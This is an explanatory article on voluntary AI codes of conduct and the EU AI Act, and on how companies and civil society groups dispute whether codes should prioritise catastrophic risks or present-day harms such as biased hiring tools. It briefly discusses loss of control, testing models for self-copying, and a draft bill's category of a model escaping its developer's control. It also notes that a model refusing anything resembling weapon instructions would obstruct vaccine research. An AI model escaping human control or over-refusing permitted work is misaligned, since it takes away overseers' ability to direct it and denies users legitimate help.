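# Long-term risks or present-day harms in AI codes of conduct: the positions of industry and civil society

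## AI codes of conduct and the dispute over their emphasis

An AI code of conduct is a written set of commitments that AI companies sign voluntarily, usually at a government's request. The commitments cover how a company develops and releases its systems, including which dangers it tests for, how it protects its models from theft, and what it tells the public. Governments turned to these codes in 2023, when chatbots and image generators were spreading faster than legislatures could write laws for them. Companies and campaigners have argued ever since about which dangers the codes should put first.

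### Three kinds of code

The simplest kind of AI code of conduct is a company's own pledge. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would adopt as its models grew more capable. No government negotiated the text, and the company can revise it when it likes.

In a government-brokered pledge, officials and several companies agree on a common text, and the companies then publicly put their names to it. The best-known example is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. It contains eight commitments, which the companies intended to keep until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but no penalty for breaking them. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is looser still. The G7, a group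 of large industrial democracies, offered eleven actions as voluntary guidance that companies, universities and civil society groups may endorse. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that, at the code's launch, the governments were still trying to persuade companies to commit and had released no list of signatories.

A compliance code explains duties set by law. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the duties apply either way. Among the main codes, the EU's, which it calls a code of practice, is the only one of this kind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary tool to help industry comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

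| Code | Date | Kind | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary AI commitments | July 2023 | Government-brokered pledge | Voluntary; no penalties |
| Canada's code for advanced generative AI systems | September 2023 | Government-brokered pledge | Voluntary; a stopgap ahead of a planned law |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | Government-brokered guidance | Voluntary; open to any organisation |
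| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Government-brokered pledge | Voluntary; no penalties |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Compliance code | Voluntary to sign; the duties behind it are binding |

Governments meant several of these texts to be temporary, but Canada's September 2023 code remained in place after the bill that was to follow it lapsed in January 2025. Whatever a voluntary code leaves out may therefore stay outside AI-specific rules for years, although older laws on discrimination, privacy and fraud still apply.

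### What the parties disagree about

In the usual account, companies prefer commitments that address long-term risks and exclude systems already on the market. These risks are severe, large-scale dangers that companies expect mainly from more capable future models, such as help with making weapons or the loss of human control. Many civil society groups, which are non-profits working on issues such as rights, consumer protection and child safety, want codes to begin with present-day harms. These are harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent. Neither camp is united, and some non-profits, for example, work mainly on catastrophic risk.

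A code can name both long-term risks and present-day harms and still favour one of them. The White House commitments list bias and discrimination alongside biological weapons as subjects for testing. But where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company could therefore sign without committing to bias tests on chatbots already in use.

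### Four contrasts under two labels

People use "long-term" and "present-day" to describe four things at once: when a harm occurs, how good the evidence for it is, how large it is, and whether it comes from what a model can do or from what people use it for. A harm can be long-term in one of these senses and present-day in another.

| | Discrimination in hiring | AI-enabled cyberattack | Loss of control |
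|---|---|---|---|
| When the harm comes | Now | Now, with worse possible as models improve | Mainly in the future |
| Evidence | Documented cases, though a single applicant can rarely prove one | Documented attacks; dispute over how much the AI added | Behaviour in tests and inside developers' own systems; no record of large-scale harm |
| Size | One applicant at a time, but large in total if many employers use the same tool | From one company's data to a national power grid | Potentially the whole of society |
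| Capability or use | Mainly use | Capability, in the hands of an attacker | Mainly capability |

Hiring discrimination is the standard example of a present-day harm. The European Commission warns in its *Employment* guidance that AI systems in recruitment may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. A system that learns from an employer's past decisions also learns the prejudices in them. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after its staff found that it marked down CVs mentioning women's clubs or colleges. The harm depends partly on use, since the software harms no applicant until an employer lets it rank people. But the bias may already be in the underlying model, and every tool built on that model can inherit it.

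Cyberattacks are hard to classify as either a long-term risk or a present-day harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. This is a documented present-day harm, but it is also one of the severe capability risks that companies are said to prioritise. It is also hard to fix, because the ability to find and exploit software flaws is useful for defence too. The White House and G7 texts both note this, and both call for companies to examine whether a system can help with such work.

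Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Of the three examples, it comes closest to what people mean by a long-term risk. The label "long-term" is still slightly misleading, because developers can test today for abilities that would make loss of control more likely. The White House and G7 lists both include one of these abilities, a model's capacity to copy itself.

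*Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It prescribes no formula, but the simplest reading is to multiply the two. If a hypothetical event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring ten million people, the expected number of victims is ten thousand. A practice that is certain to injure ten thousand job applicants equally badly has the same expected number of victims, so this calculation gives both harms equal weight regardless of which would occur sooner.

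The risk estimate then depends on the probability of harm. For hiring tools, researchers can estimate that probability by submitting matched applications and counting the outcomes. No such record exists for loss of control, so multiplying probability by size may reflect the estimator's assumptions more than anything else. A company that prioritizes the size of a harm and a rights group that prioritizes evidence can both reasonably claim to take a risk-based approach. They disagree about how much to rely on an uncertain estimate, which is a harder question than whether the future matters.

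### Models and uses in the EU AI Act

The distinction between capability and use matters most in Europe, because the AI Act has separate rules for each. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages.

The EU AI Act's model rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market, must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

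Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products that depend on the model. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

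Both camps can find support in that definition. It covers fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists discrimination at scale as an example of systemic risk, alongside weapons and loss of control. However, the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much older and weaker software can also discriminate.

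The rules for high-risk uses depend on what a system is used for. Hiring systems are included because they may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers, according to *Recital 57* as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, meet quality criteria for their data, draw up technical documentation and build in logging, according to *High-risk AI systems* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Some systems are excepted, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but no exception covers systems that profile people. A tool that scores candidates on their personal characteristics therefore remains high-risk.

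For example, a developer might release a large language model, a software firm might build a CV-ranking tool on it, and a supermarket chain might use the tool to draw up shortlists. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the developer. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system. The supermarket is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, and has separate duties. The EU code of practice covers only the developer. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. An applicant whom the tool unfairly rejects would look for protection first to the high-risk rules and ordinary discrimination law.

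The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year later. The rules for high-risk uses were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Because of the delay, the parts of the Act that deal with discrimination do not yet apply to hiring. This makes it harder to settle the dispute by arguing that the code can concentrate on the most advanced models because other parts of the Act cover discrimination.

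The same regulation that delayed action on some present-day harms added a ban on AI systems whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

### What signing the EU code brings

Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the general duties for model providers, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A signatory can offer its adherence to the code as evidence, but the Commission can still find that it has broken the law. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, has a stronger position. It receives a "presumption of conformity", meaning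 that the authorities must start from the assumption that it complies, so far as the standard covers the duty in question. Summaries of the code often state incorrectly that signatories receive this presumption too.

In the preamble to a July 2026 regulation, legislators described the codes as having "limited legal effect" and noted that they give no presumption of conformity. For that reason, they removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It had already done so for the 2025 code, together with the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

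The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The European Commission states in its advice on signing that it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. A company that does not sign must report its own measures and explain why they suffice, for instance by comparing them one by one with those in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Full enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission still regards technical discussions with providers as its first tool, but it can now demand changes, impose fines or have a model withdrawn from the market.

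Signing a code may also affect the size of a fine from the Commission, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to consider the commitments a company has made in a code, but does not set a specific reduction.

A company can receive some of the benefits without signing the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Any signatory may withdraw at any time. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but is subject to the same law as Google and OpenAI, which signed.

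The code has limited legal effect, but its emphasis still matters to both camps. If the Commission supervises signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the code, it is likely to pay more attention to dangers the code specifies than to those it leaves to a company's judgement. The Commission also suggests that companies outside the code compare their own measures with it, so the code's priorities can influence even those that refused to sign.

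## What companies ask for and the reasons they give

AI companies' public statements about what a code should contain only partly support the usual account. In 2023, several of the largest developers asked governments to focus on models more capable than any yet released. Others wanted rules on how AI is used, or as few rules as possible. Some of the firms that warned of catastrophe also lobbied for lighter duties on their own models.

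### What companies sought in 2023

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the clearest request in *Governance of superintelligence*, a statement of May 2023. Its leaders proposed an international agency, modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy, to inspect and audit the most capable future systems. They judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies, and argued that companies and open-source projects should remain free to build models below a high threshold of capability without licences or audits. A code on those lines would exempt models already released.

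The transatlantic talks of the same month give the usual account less support. On 31 May 2023, at a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, Sweden, Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission announced plans for a voluntary code. *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023) summarises what the invited speakers told officials and records no request to exempt existing systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI was advancing quickly but was poorly measured, and asked both governments to fund work on tests and eventually to adopt common ones. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, hoped countries would move together to regulate uses of AI, which is close to what many campaigners want. Jonas Andrulis of the German developer Aleph Alpha asked officials to regulate only where necessary.

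Two months later, seven companies accepted the White House commitments, which name cybersecurity and biosecurity as priority areas, as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Officials helped shape that text, so it does not show who wanted its focus on future models. The companies' own preference is easier to see in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the commitments. Its founders defined frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing models, which excluded every model they were selling at the time.

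Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In November, Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) alleged more broadly that large companies wanted the EU to leave advanced systems unregulated. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, calculated in *Byte by byte* (2023) that the tech sector's EU lobbying budgets had grown from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million, mostly because of the largest firms. These budgets show how much the companies cared about EU rules, but not what they asked for. On this evidence, the large developers favoured addressing long-term risks through voluntary promises and were much less keen on binding duties for the same models.

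### Severity, expertise and existing law

The most familiar reason for putting long-term risks first is their severity. In the week of the Luleå meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Science|Business reported in *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023). On this reasoning, a code should give its limited space to irreversible harms, such as a pandemic, rather than to those a developer can fix by retraining, such as a chatbot that insults its users. Amodei was still reasoning this way in June 2026, when he proposed that evaluators concentrate on biological weapons, cybersecurity, control over AI systems and the ability of AI to carry out AI research, and that governments be able to block a model on those four grounds only, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says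 government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*.

Severity alone does not settle the matter, because the probability of the worst outcomes is still a judgement. Present-day harms can also be hard to reverse, since correcting a biased algorithm does little for the people it has already harmed. According to the article in Social Europe, biased algorithms in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of people, with disastrous effects on their lives and livelihoods.

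Companies also cite their special knowledge. Frontier developers run the largest models before anyone else and see their failures first, so they have some claim to know which tests are worth doing. Tech7 (2024), a statement by technology industry associations from the G7 countries, called co-design with industry the only way to achieve effective AI governance. At the G7 summit of June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) welcomed the idea but warned that industry standards usually deal with how a technology works and seldom with its effects on people, such as discrimination or lost jobs. A developer's engineers likewise know much more about what their model can do than about what happens when a welfare office uses it.

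Amodei's own argument for testing is also hard to reconcile with exemptions for existing systems. Science|Business reported that he said at Luleå that no one really knows what an AI system can do until millions of people have it. If so, the models already on the market are good candidates for testing for dangerous capabilities.

Companies also argue that the law already deals with many present-day harms. In *Governing AI*, a May 2023 policy paper, Microsoft argued that governments should apply existing legal protections to the applications people use, and reserve new licences for highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Sex discrimination in hiring, for example, is generally illegal whether a manager or a program draws up the shortlist. By contrast, hardly any law in 2023 required developers to check whether their models could help someone make a pathogen. Anthropic (2026)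 kept the same division in its June 2026 framework for advanced AI, proposing that any federal law displace state law only in specific functions, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and that compliance with it give no immunity under other state laws.

A rejected applicant's legal right is hard to enforce because she seldom knows that software ranked her and cannot compare her score with anyone else's. The right may be of little use without the evidence that testing and documentation would provide. In Europe, the delay to the high-risk rules has postponed that documentation for hiring tools.

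### Who should answer for a biased hiring tool

The industry argument with the largest consequences for codes is that deployers should be responsible for harm because it arises in use. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time published the following year, OpenAI maintained that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties belonged with the companies that apply a model to such uses. The Tech7 associations made a softer version of the argument, asking for principles that fit each firm's role in the value chain.

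In the earlier example, a supermarket chain draws up shortlists with a CV-ranking tool that a software firm has built on a developer's language model. The model might associate captaining a football team with leadership, which would harm nobody in a short story but could favour men in a ranking of job applicants. The developer cannot foresee every use and may not know that the tool exists. The software firm writes the instructions, chooses the examples of good candidates and decides whether the model sees names. The supermarket decides whether a manager reads the lowest-ranked CVs. A developer that had to answer for all these choices might well forbid all recruitment uses, including careful ones.

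Critics reply that only the model's provider can inspect and clean the data it learned from. In a hypothetical test of this argument, the software firm runs 1,000 pairs of CVs through its tool. The CVs in each pair have equal qualifications, but one has a man's name and hobbies more common among men, and the other a woman's name and hobbies more common among women. The tool shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women. When the firm removes the names, the gap shrinks from 60 to 35, because the model still responds to the hobbies.

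The firm has found and reduced the bias without seeing any training data. It can also remove its own examples to check whether they are causing the bias. It cannot trace the remaining gap further, because developers rarely let customers examine a model's training data. Open models only partly solve this, since many developers that publish a model for download still keep the training data to themselves. Also, if 200 software firms build on the same model, each must find and patch a fault that the developer might have reduced once for all of them.

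Cleaning the training data is the weaker half of the critics' reply. Developers train on far more text than people can read, and so much ordinary writing associates men with leadership that nobody could simply delete the association. Developers can still test the model before release, adjust its behaviour with further training and tell customers which biases remain. Employers who use the model also need to run checks, because only they know who applied and who got the job.

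| Task | Model developer | Software firm | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the model's training data | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Reduce bias in the underlying model | Yes, for all customers | Partly, for its own tool | No |
| Test how the tool ranks CVs | Only by imitating the tool | Yes | Yes, if its contract allows |
| Compare applicants with hires | No | Only with the employer's data | Yes |

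Small technology companies that use large developers' AI systems have also objected to those developers' argument. In *DIGITAL SME responds to G7 survey on Code of Conduct* (2023), the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained on behalf of such companies that global developers make no legally binding commitments to the quality and reliability of their systems. Without such commitments, customers have to check the systems themselves and bear the risk.

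Courts have begun to extend responsibility from the companies that use AI products to the companies that make them, but not to the developers of the underlying models. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue a discrimination claim against the software company Workday, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening tools. The case does not establish that the developer of a general-purpose model underlying such tools would be liable.

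The G7 code of conduct applies only to developers of advanced AI and not to businesses that deploy it, as Schildkraut and Millar explained in *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024). If developers are not responsible for harms that arise in use, a code for developers will contain little about discrimination, and the employers who are responsible will not have signed it.

### Motives that critics attribute to companies

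Critics suspect that the companies chose their priorities more for convenience than for the reasons they give, since a promise about a model that does not yet exist requires no change to any product on sale. In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, points to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He told Congress that regulation was "essential", and within fifteen months was lobbying against what the institute describes as a minor safety provision. This is consistent with the critics' suspicion, although a company can sincerely want regulation and still object to a particular clause.

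When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models, it acknowledged that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Supporting the law therefore required little change from Anthropic, but the law also attached financial penalties to promises that companies could previously drop at will.

Critics also suspect that safety rules burden smaller rivals. If a set of tests cost €5 million, for example, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with €10 billion a year and 10% for one with €50 million. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut down open AI research and leave a few companies in control. The companies can point to exemptions they have supported. OpenAI wanted no licences below its threshold,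 and Anthropic praised SB 53 for sparing start-ups. These exemptions address the concern about small firms, but not about a competitor that is about to catch up.

Some critics treat companies' warnings about severe risks as advertising. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported a long-standing accusation that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", or promoting its products by dwelling on how dangerously good they are. Public statements cannot prove what a company's leaders privately believe. A self-interested argument may still be correct, so whether severe risks deserve attention depends on the evidence for them.

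### Divisions among companies

LeCun's attack shows that the companies do not share a single view. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that Meta announced in February 2025, months before the EU code was final, that it would not sign. When the final text appeared in July, Meta objected that it created legal uncertainty for model developers and went beyond the AI Act. Meta's refusal covered the whole code, including the safety chapter. But Meta had accepted the voluntary White House and Seoul pledges, which suggests that it was more concerned about legal consequences than about the subject of safety.

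Developers of open models have a practical reason to be wary of long-term commitments. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, but a developer can do neither once thousands of people have downloaded a copy. The seven companies behind the White House commitments never resolved this problem. Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitments give no details on how a company should decide whether to release a model openly, and that the signatories differed substantially on the question.

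Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to businesses, signed the Seoul commitments on severe risks. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, its research chief, Sara Hooker, said the company's response centred on privacy, security, data and the effects of AI across languages, while other companies were more focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks" (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Cohere's customers are companies with confidential data to protect, so its priorities follow its business as clearly as any frontier laboratory's do. The Seoul pledge was worded loosely enough for Cohere to respond to it with a plan about privacy. xAI made the opposite choice in Europe, where it signed only the safety and security chapter.

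Companies have also signed pledges that deal only with present-day harms. In April 2024 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others adopted principles, which the child-protection group Thorn had helped write, against using generative AI for child sexual abuse. That September, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and several dating and social platforms endorsed voluntary principles on image-based sexual abuse, which means making or sharing intimate images without consent.

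The White House announced a related set of promises on the same day. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed, among other things, to remove nude images from training data when appropriate, depending on the model's purpose. On the strict version of the companies' argument, a person who makes a fake nude of a classmate is misusing a tool and is to blame for the harm. The five developers still agreed to change their training data, which is much of what critics ask them to do about hiring. Prejudice in hiring is harder to address this way, because a filter can recognise a nude image far more easily than a prejudice spread across millions of sentences.

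### Anthropic's 2026 bill

By 2026 the leading developers were proposing laws as well as signing pledges. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on the most capable systems, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analysed clause by clause for Congress. Anthropic put forward its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. The company asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless there was a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

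In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a release.

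A hiring tool could not meet this test no matter how many applicants it wrongly rejected, because discrimination is not one of the three sources of danger. The draft would override some state laws on frontier AI but keep state civil-rights and child-safety laws in place. This follows the division Microsoft proposed in 2023, with new powers for catastrophic risks and existing law for the rest.

The loudest criticism came from people who share Anthropic's concern with catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's version would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to sell the cheapest and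 least bothersome audits. Anthropic's draft would also require a court to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that nothing in the draft required the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim preferred some of the draft's provisions to those of the FRONTIER Act, including the ones on company security and on failures to contain a model.

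The word "imminent" is a particular problem for long-term risks because evidence about loss of control comes largely from tests and from incidents inside laboratories, and it rarely shows that disaster is close. A government that must prove imminence may have to wait until it is too late to act. But Anthropic has a recent reason to want limits on official power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for all customers the next day, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy whom Hashim quoted, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's power to enforce rules on everyone.

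Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted in law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the company was offering to fix details but had not acknowledged the central problem with the bill or with its decision to circulate it.

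## What civil society groups ask for and the reasons they give

The loudest critics of Anthropic's draft bill wanted stricter rules on catastrophic AI risks, but many civil society groups think governments and companies already focus too much on those risks. These groups want codes to begin with harms that people can document today, and some would prefer binding law to a code.

### CDT Europe's case for ranking by evidence

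CDT Europe, a Brussels-based digital rights group, gave the fullest statement of this view in its December 2024 comments on the first draft of the EU code of practice. The draft listed the systemic risks that providers of the most advanced models would have to assess. The list began with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and ended with "large-scale illegal discrimination", an order that CDT Europe called backwards.

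CDT Europe accepted that the AI Act defines risk by both probability and severity, but thought the drafters had ranked risks by severity. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models posed a significant marginal risk of cyberattacks or weapons, meaning a risk beyond what other technology already makes possible. For example, a chatbot that gives a would-be poisoner no more help than a library adds little to the danger, even if the poison is deadly. The group also thought loss of control was so loosely defined that companies would struggle to measure or reduce it.

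The other half of the argument is that testing resources are scarce. The drafters did not mean their list of risks to be complete, but CDT Europe expected providers to give the listed risks priority because the code would oblige them to. An engineer who spends a month testing whether a model helps with pathogens cannot spend that month testing whether it marks down women's CVs. CDT Europe was especially worried about small firms and open-source projects, but this is the weaker part of its case, because the list applies only to models with systemic risk, and few small firms can afford the computing power to train one. Large companies also have a limited number of skilled testers, but they can hire more.

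For discrimination, CDT Europe could cite research on existing general-purpose models, including an audit of race and gender bias in how GPT models handle hiring and a study of models' prejudice against speakers of particular dialects. These studies test models and do not count people who lost a job. Safety researchers offer the same type of evidence for dangerous capabilities. Inferring harm from the hiring audits takes fewer assumptions, because employers do use language models to sort applicants.

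### What CDT Europe wanted in the code

CDT Europe asked the drafters to remove "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination. It feared that "large-scale" would lead companies to neglect small minorities, whom discrimination law exists to protect. It also considered the word unnecessary, since general-purpose models are a concern because so many products use them. It considered "illegal" too narrow because nobody yet knew how discrimination law applied to these models, and because EU law leaves out some relevant grounds, such as social and economic status.

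CDT Europe proposed replacing the draft's wording with a definition that covers bias in any highly consequential decision. It borrowed the idea of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects from EU data protection law. For example, a CV-ranking tool that marks down applicants from poor districts might not break any discrimination law, but its bias would fall within CDT Europe's definition.

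The group also wanted the list to include child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented. Researchers had found abuse images in training data, and models that learn from such data can generate more. The most effective detection tools compare a file with a database of known images, so they miss newly generated ones. CDT Europe also pointed out that the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, treats gender-based violence as a systemic risk for the sites that spread such images, while the draft code had no similar requirement for the companies whose models create them. It argued that the request was in line with what the industry accepted, since many developers had already endorsed the voluntary principles on image-based sexual abuse. EU legislators have since gone further than the request with their 2026 ban on systems that make intimate images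 without consent.

CDT Europe wanted the code to name both invasions of privacy and mass surveillance. Developers collect personal data from the web without telling the people concerned, and models can memorise and later reproduce some of it. Studies have found that models with greater capacity memorise more. This finding helps rights groups argue that a present-day harm falls within the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, because it links the harm to the most capable models.

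CDT Europe then asked the drafters to reorder the list from the least to the most speculative risk, or to state that the order had no significance. It did not ask them to remove weapons or cyberattacks from the list. By March 2025 a later draft had made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights, and civil society groups objected in a joint letter that CDT (2025) published.

CDT Europe also made two requests that had little to do with the ranking. It wanted developers to share their test results and their methods for finding biased data with the firms that build on their models, because the draft reserved much of this information for the EU's AI Office. The software firm in the hiring example could then learn which biases the developer had found before starting its own search.

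It also wanted explicit protection for free expression. Vaccine research can look much like instructions for a biological weapon, so a model that refuses everything resembling such instructions will also obstruct vaccine research. CDT Europe saw a similar risk in its own proposals, warning that crude measures against sexual imagery could interfere with sex education.

### Workers, borrowers and children

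CDT Europe's submission makes, in more legal terms, a complaint that many other groups had made a year earlier. On 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and experts sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories listed in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) included the British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International, Mozilla and Consumers International.

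Civil society groups objected that the UK's global AI summit focused too much on remote risks from "frontier" systems, and that the companies building those systems were helping to shape the rules. As examples of present-day harms, they cited a worker fired by an algorithm, a loan applicant judged by postcode, and people under biometric surveillance or flagged by predictive policing. Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) urged the government not to let "speculative discourses" on existential threats lead the event.

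The signatories' main reason was fairness to the people who bear the harm. Someone who has lost a job or a loan because of faulty software has a claim on governments now, whatever the future risks turn out to be. They complained in the letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected.

A code of conduct for model developers may not help the people in the letter's examples. Employers, lenders and police forces run the software that affects them, and much of it does not use a general-purpose model. If OpenAI promised to test ChatGPT for bias, that would not help someone flagged by a police force's own prediction system. The letter was also a protest about a summit's agenda and guest list, and did not propose clauses for a code. But the agenda affected codes, because companies made the Seoul commitments, which concentrate on severe risks, at the next summit in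 the series.

In 2026 the G7 leaders called on technology companies to build stronger protections for children into their products, including AI systems. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online and signed the 2023 letter, welcomed the call in *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable* but criticised its reliance on digital literacy, parental controls and the removal of harmful content. It argued that these measures suit an industry that would rather avoid accountability than redesign its products.

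Its executive director, Leanda Barrington-Leach, wanted governments to demand that every digital product children are likely to use be "certified safe" before it reaches the market. Companies usually test their own products under a voluntary code, but certification would stop them from selling any that failed.

### When a rare catastrophe outranks a common harm

CDT Europe asked the drafters to weigh probability and severity explicitly but gave no figures. A calculation with invented numbers shows what this would involve.

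Suppose that biased hiring tools wrongly reject 50,000 applicants a year, and count each rejection as one unit of harm. Suppose also that a pandemic started with the help of AI would kill one million people, and count each death as 1,000 units. If the probability of such a pandemic in any year is *p*, its expected harm is *p* × 1,000,000 × 1,000 units. The two harms are equal when

*p* × 1,000,000,000 = 50,000

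so *p* is 0.00005, or one in 20,000. If the yearly probability is higher than that, the pandemic should rank first. If it is lower, hiring discrimination should.

The answer depends heavily on how much weight a death receives:

| Wrongful rejections that count as much as one death (invented) | Yearly probability at which the ranking flips |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

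Some people would give mass death extra weight because a million deaths in one disaster can break a society in a way that a million separate deaths do not. If that makes each death in the pandemic ten times as bad, the middle row's threshold drops from one in 20,000 to one in 200,000. Someone who also counted the loss of all future generations could rank a catastrophe that killed everyone first at almost any probability above zero. Rights groups have reason to be suspicious of this reasoning, because a large enough severity makes evidence about probability irrelevant.

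The ranking can change again when deciding where to spend money. Suppose a given budget would prevent 20% of the wrongful rejections but would cut the probability of the pandemic by only 1%. Spending it on hiring saves 10,000 units. Spending it on the pandemic saves *p* × 10,000,000 units, which is now the better use only if the pandemic's yearly probability is above one in 1,000. CDT Europe's point about limited resources is strongest here, since a company can check whether a repair to a hiring model has worked. But blocking a model's answers on a few dangerous laboratory methods may be easier than ridding it of prejudice, which could be a reason to spend on the pandemic instead.

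No one can say with confidence whether the probability of such a pandemic is closer to one in 1,000 or one in 200,000. Ranking by evidence avoids guessing, but in practice it treats an unmeasured probability as if it were low.

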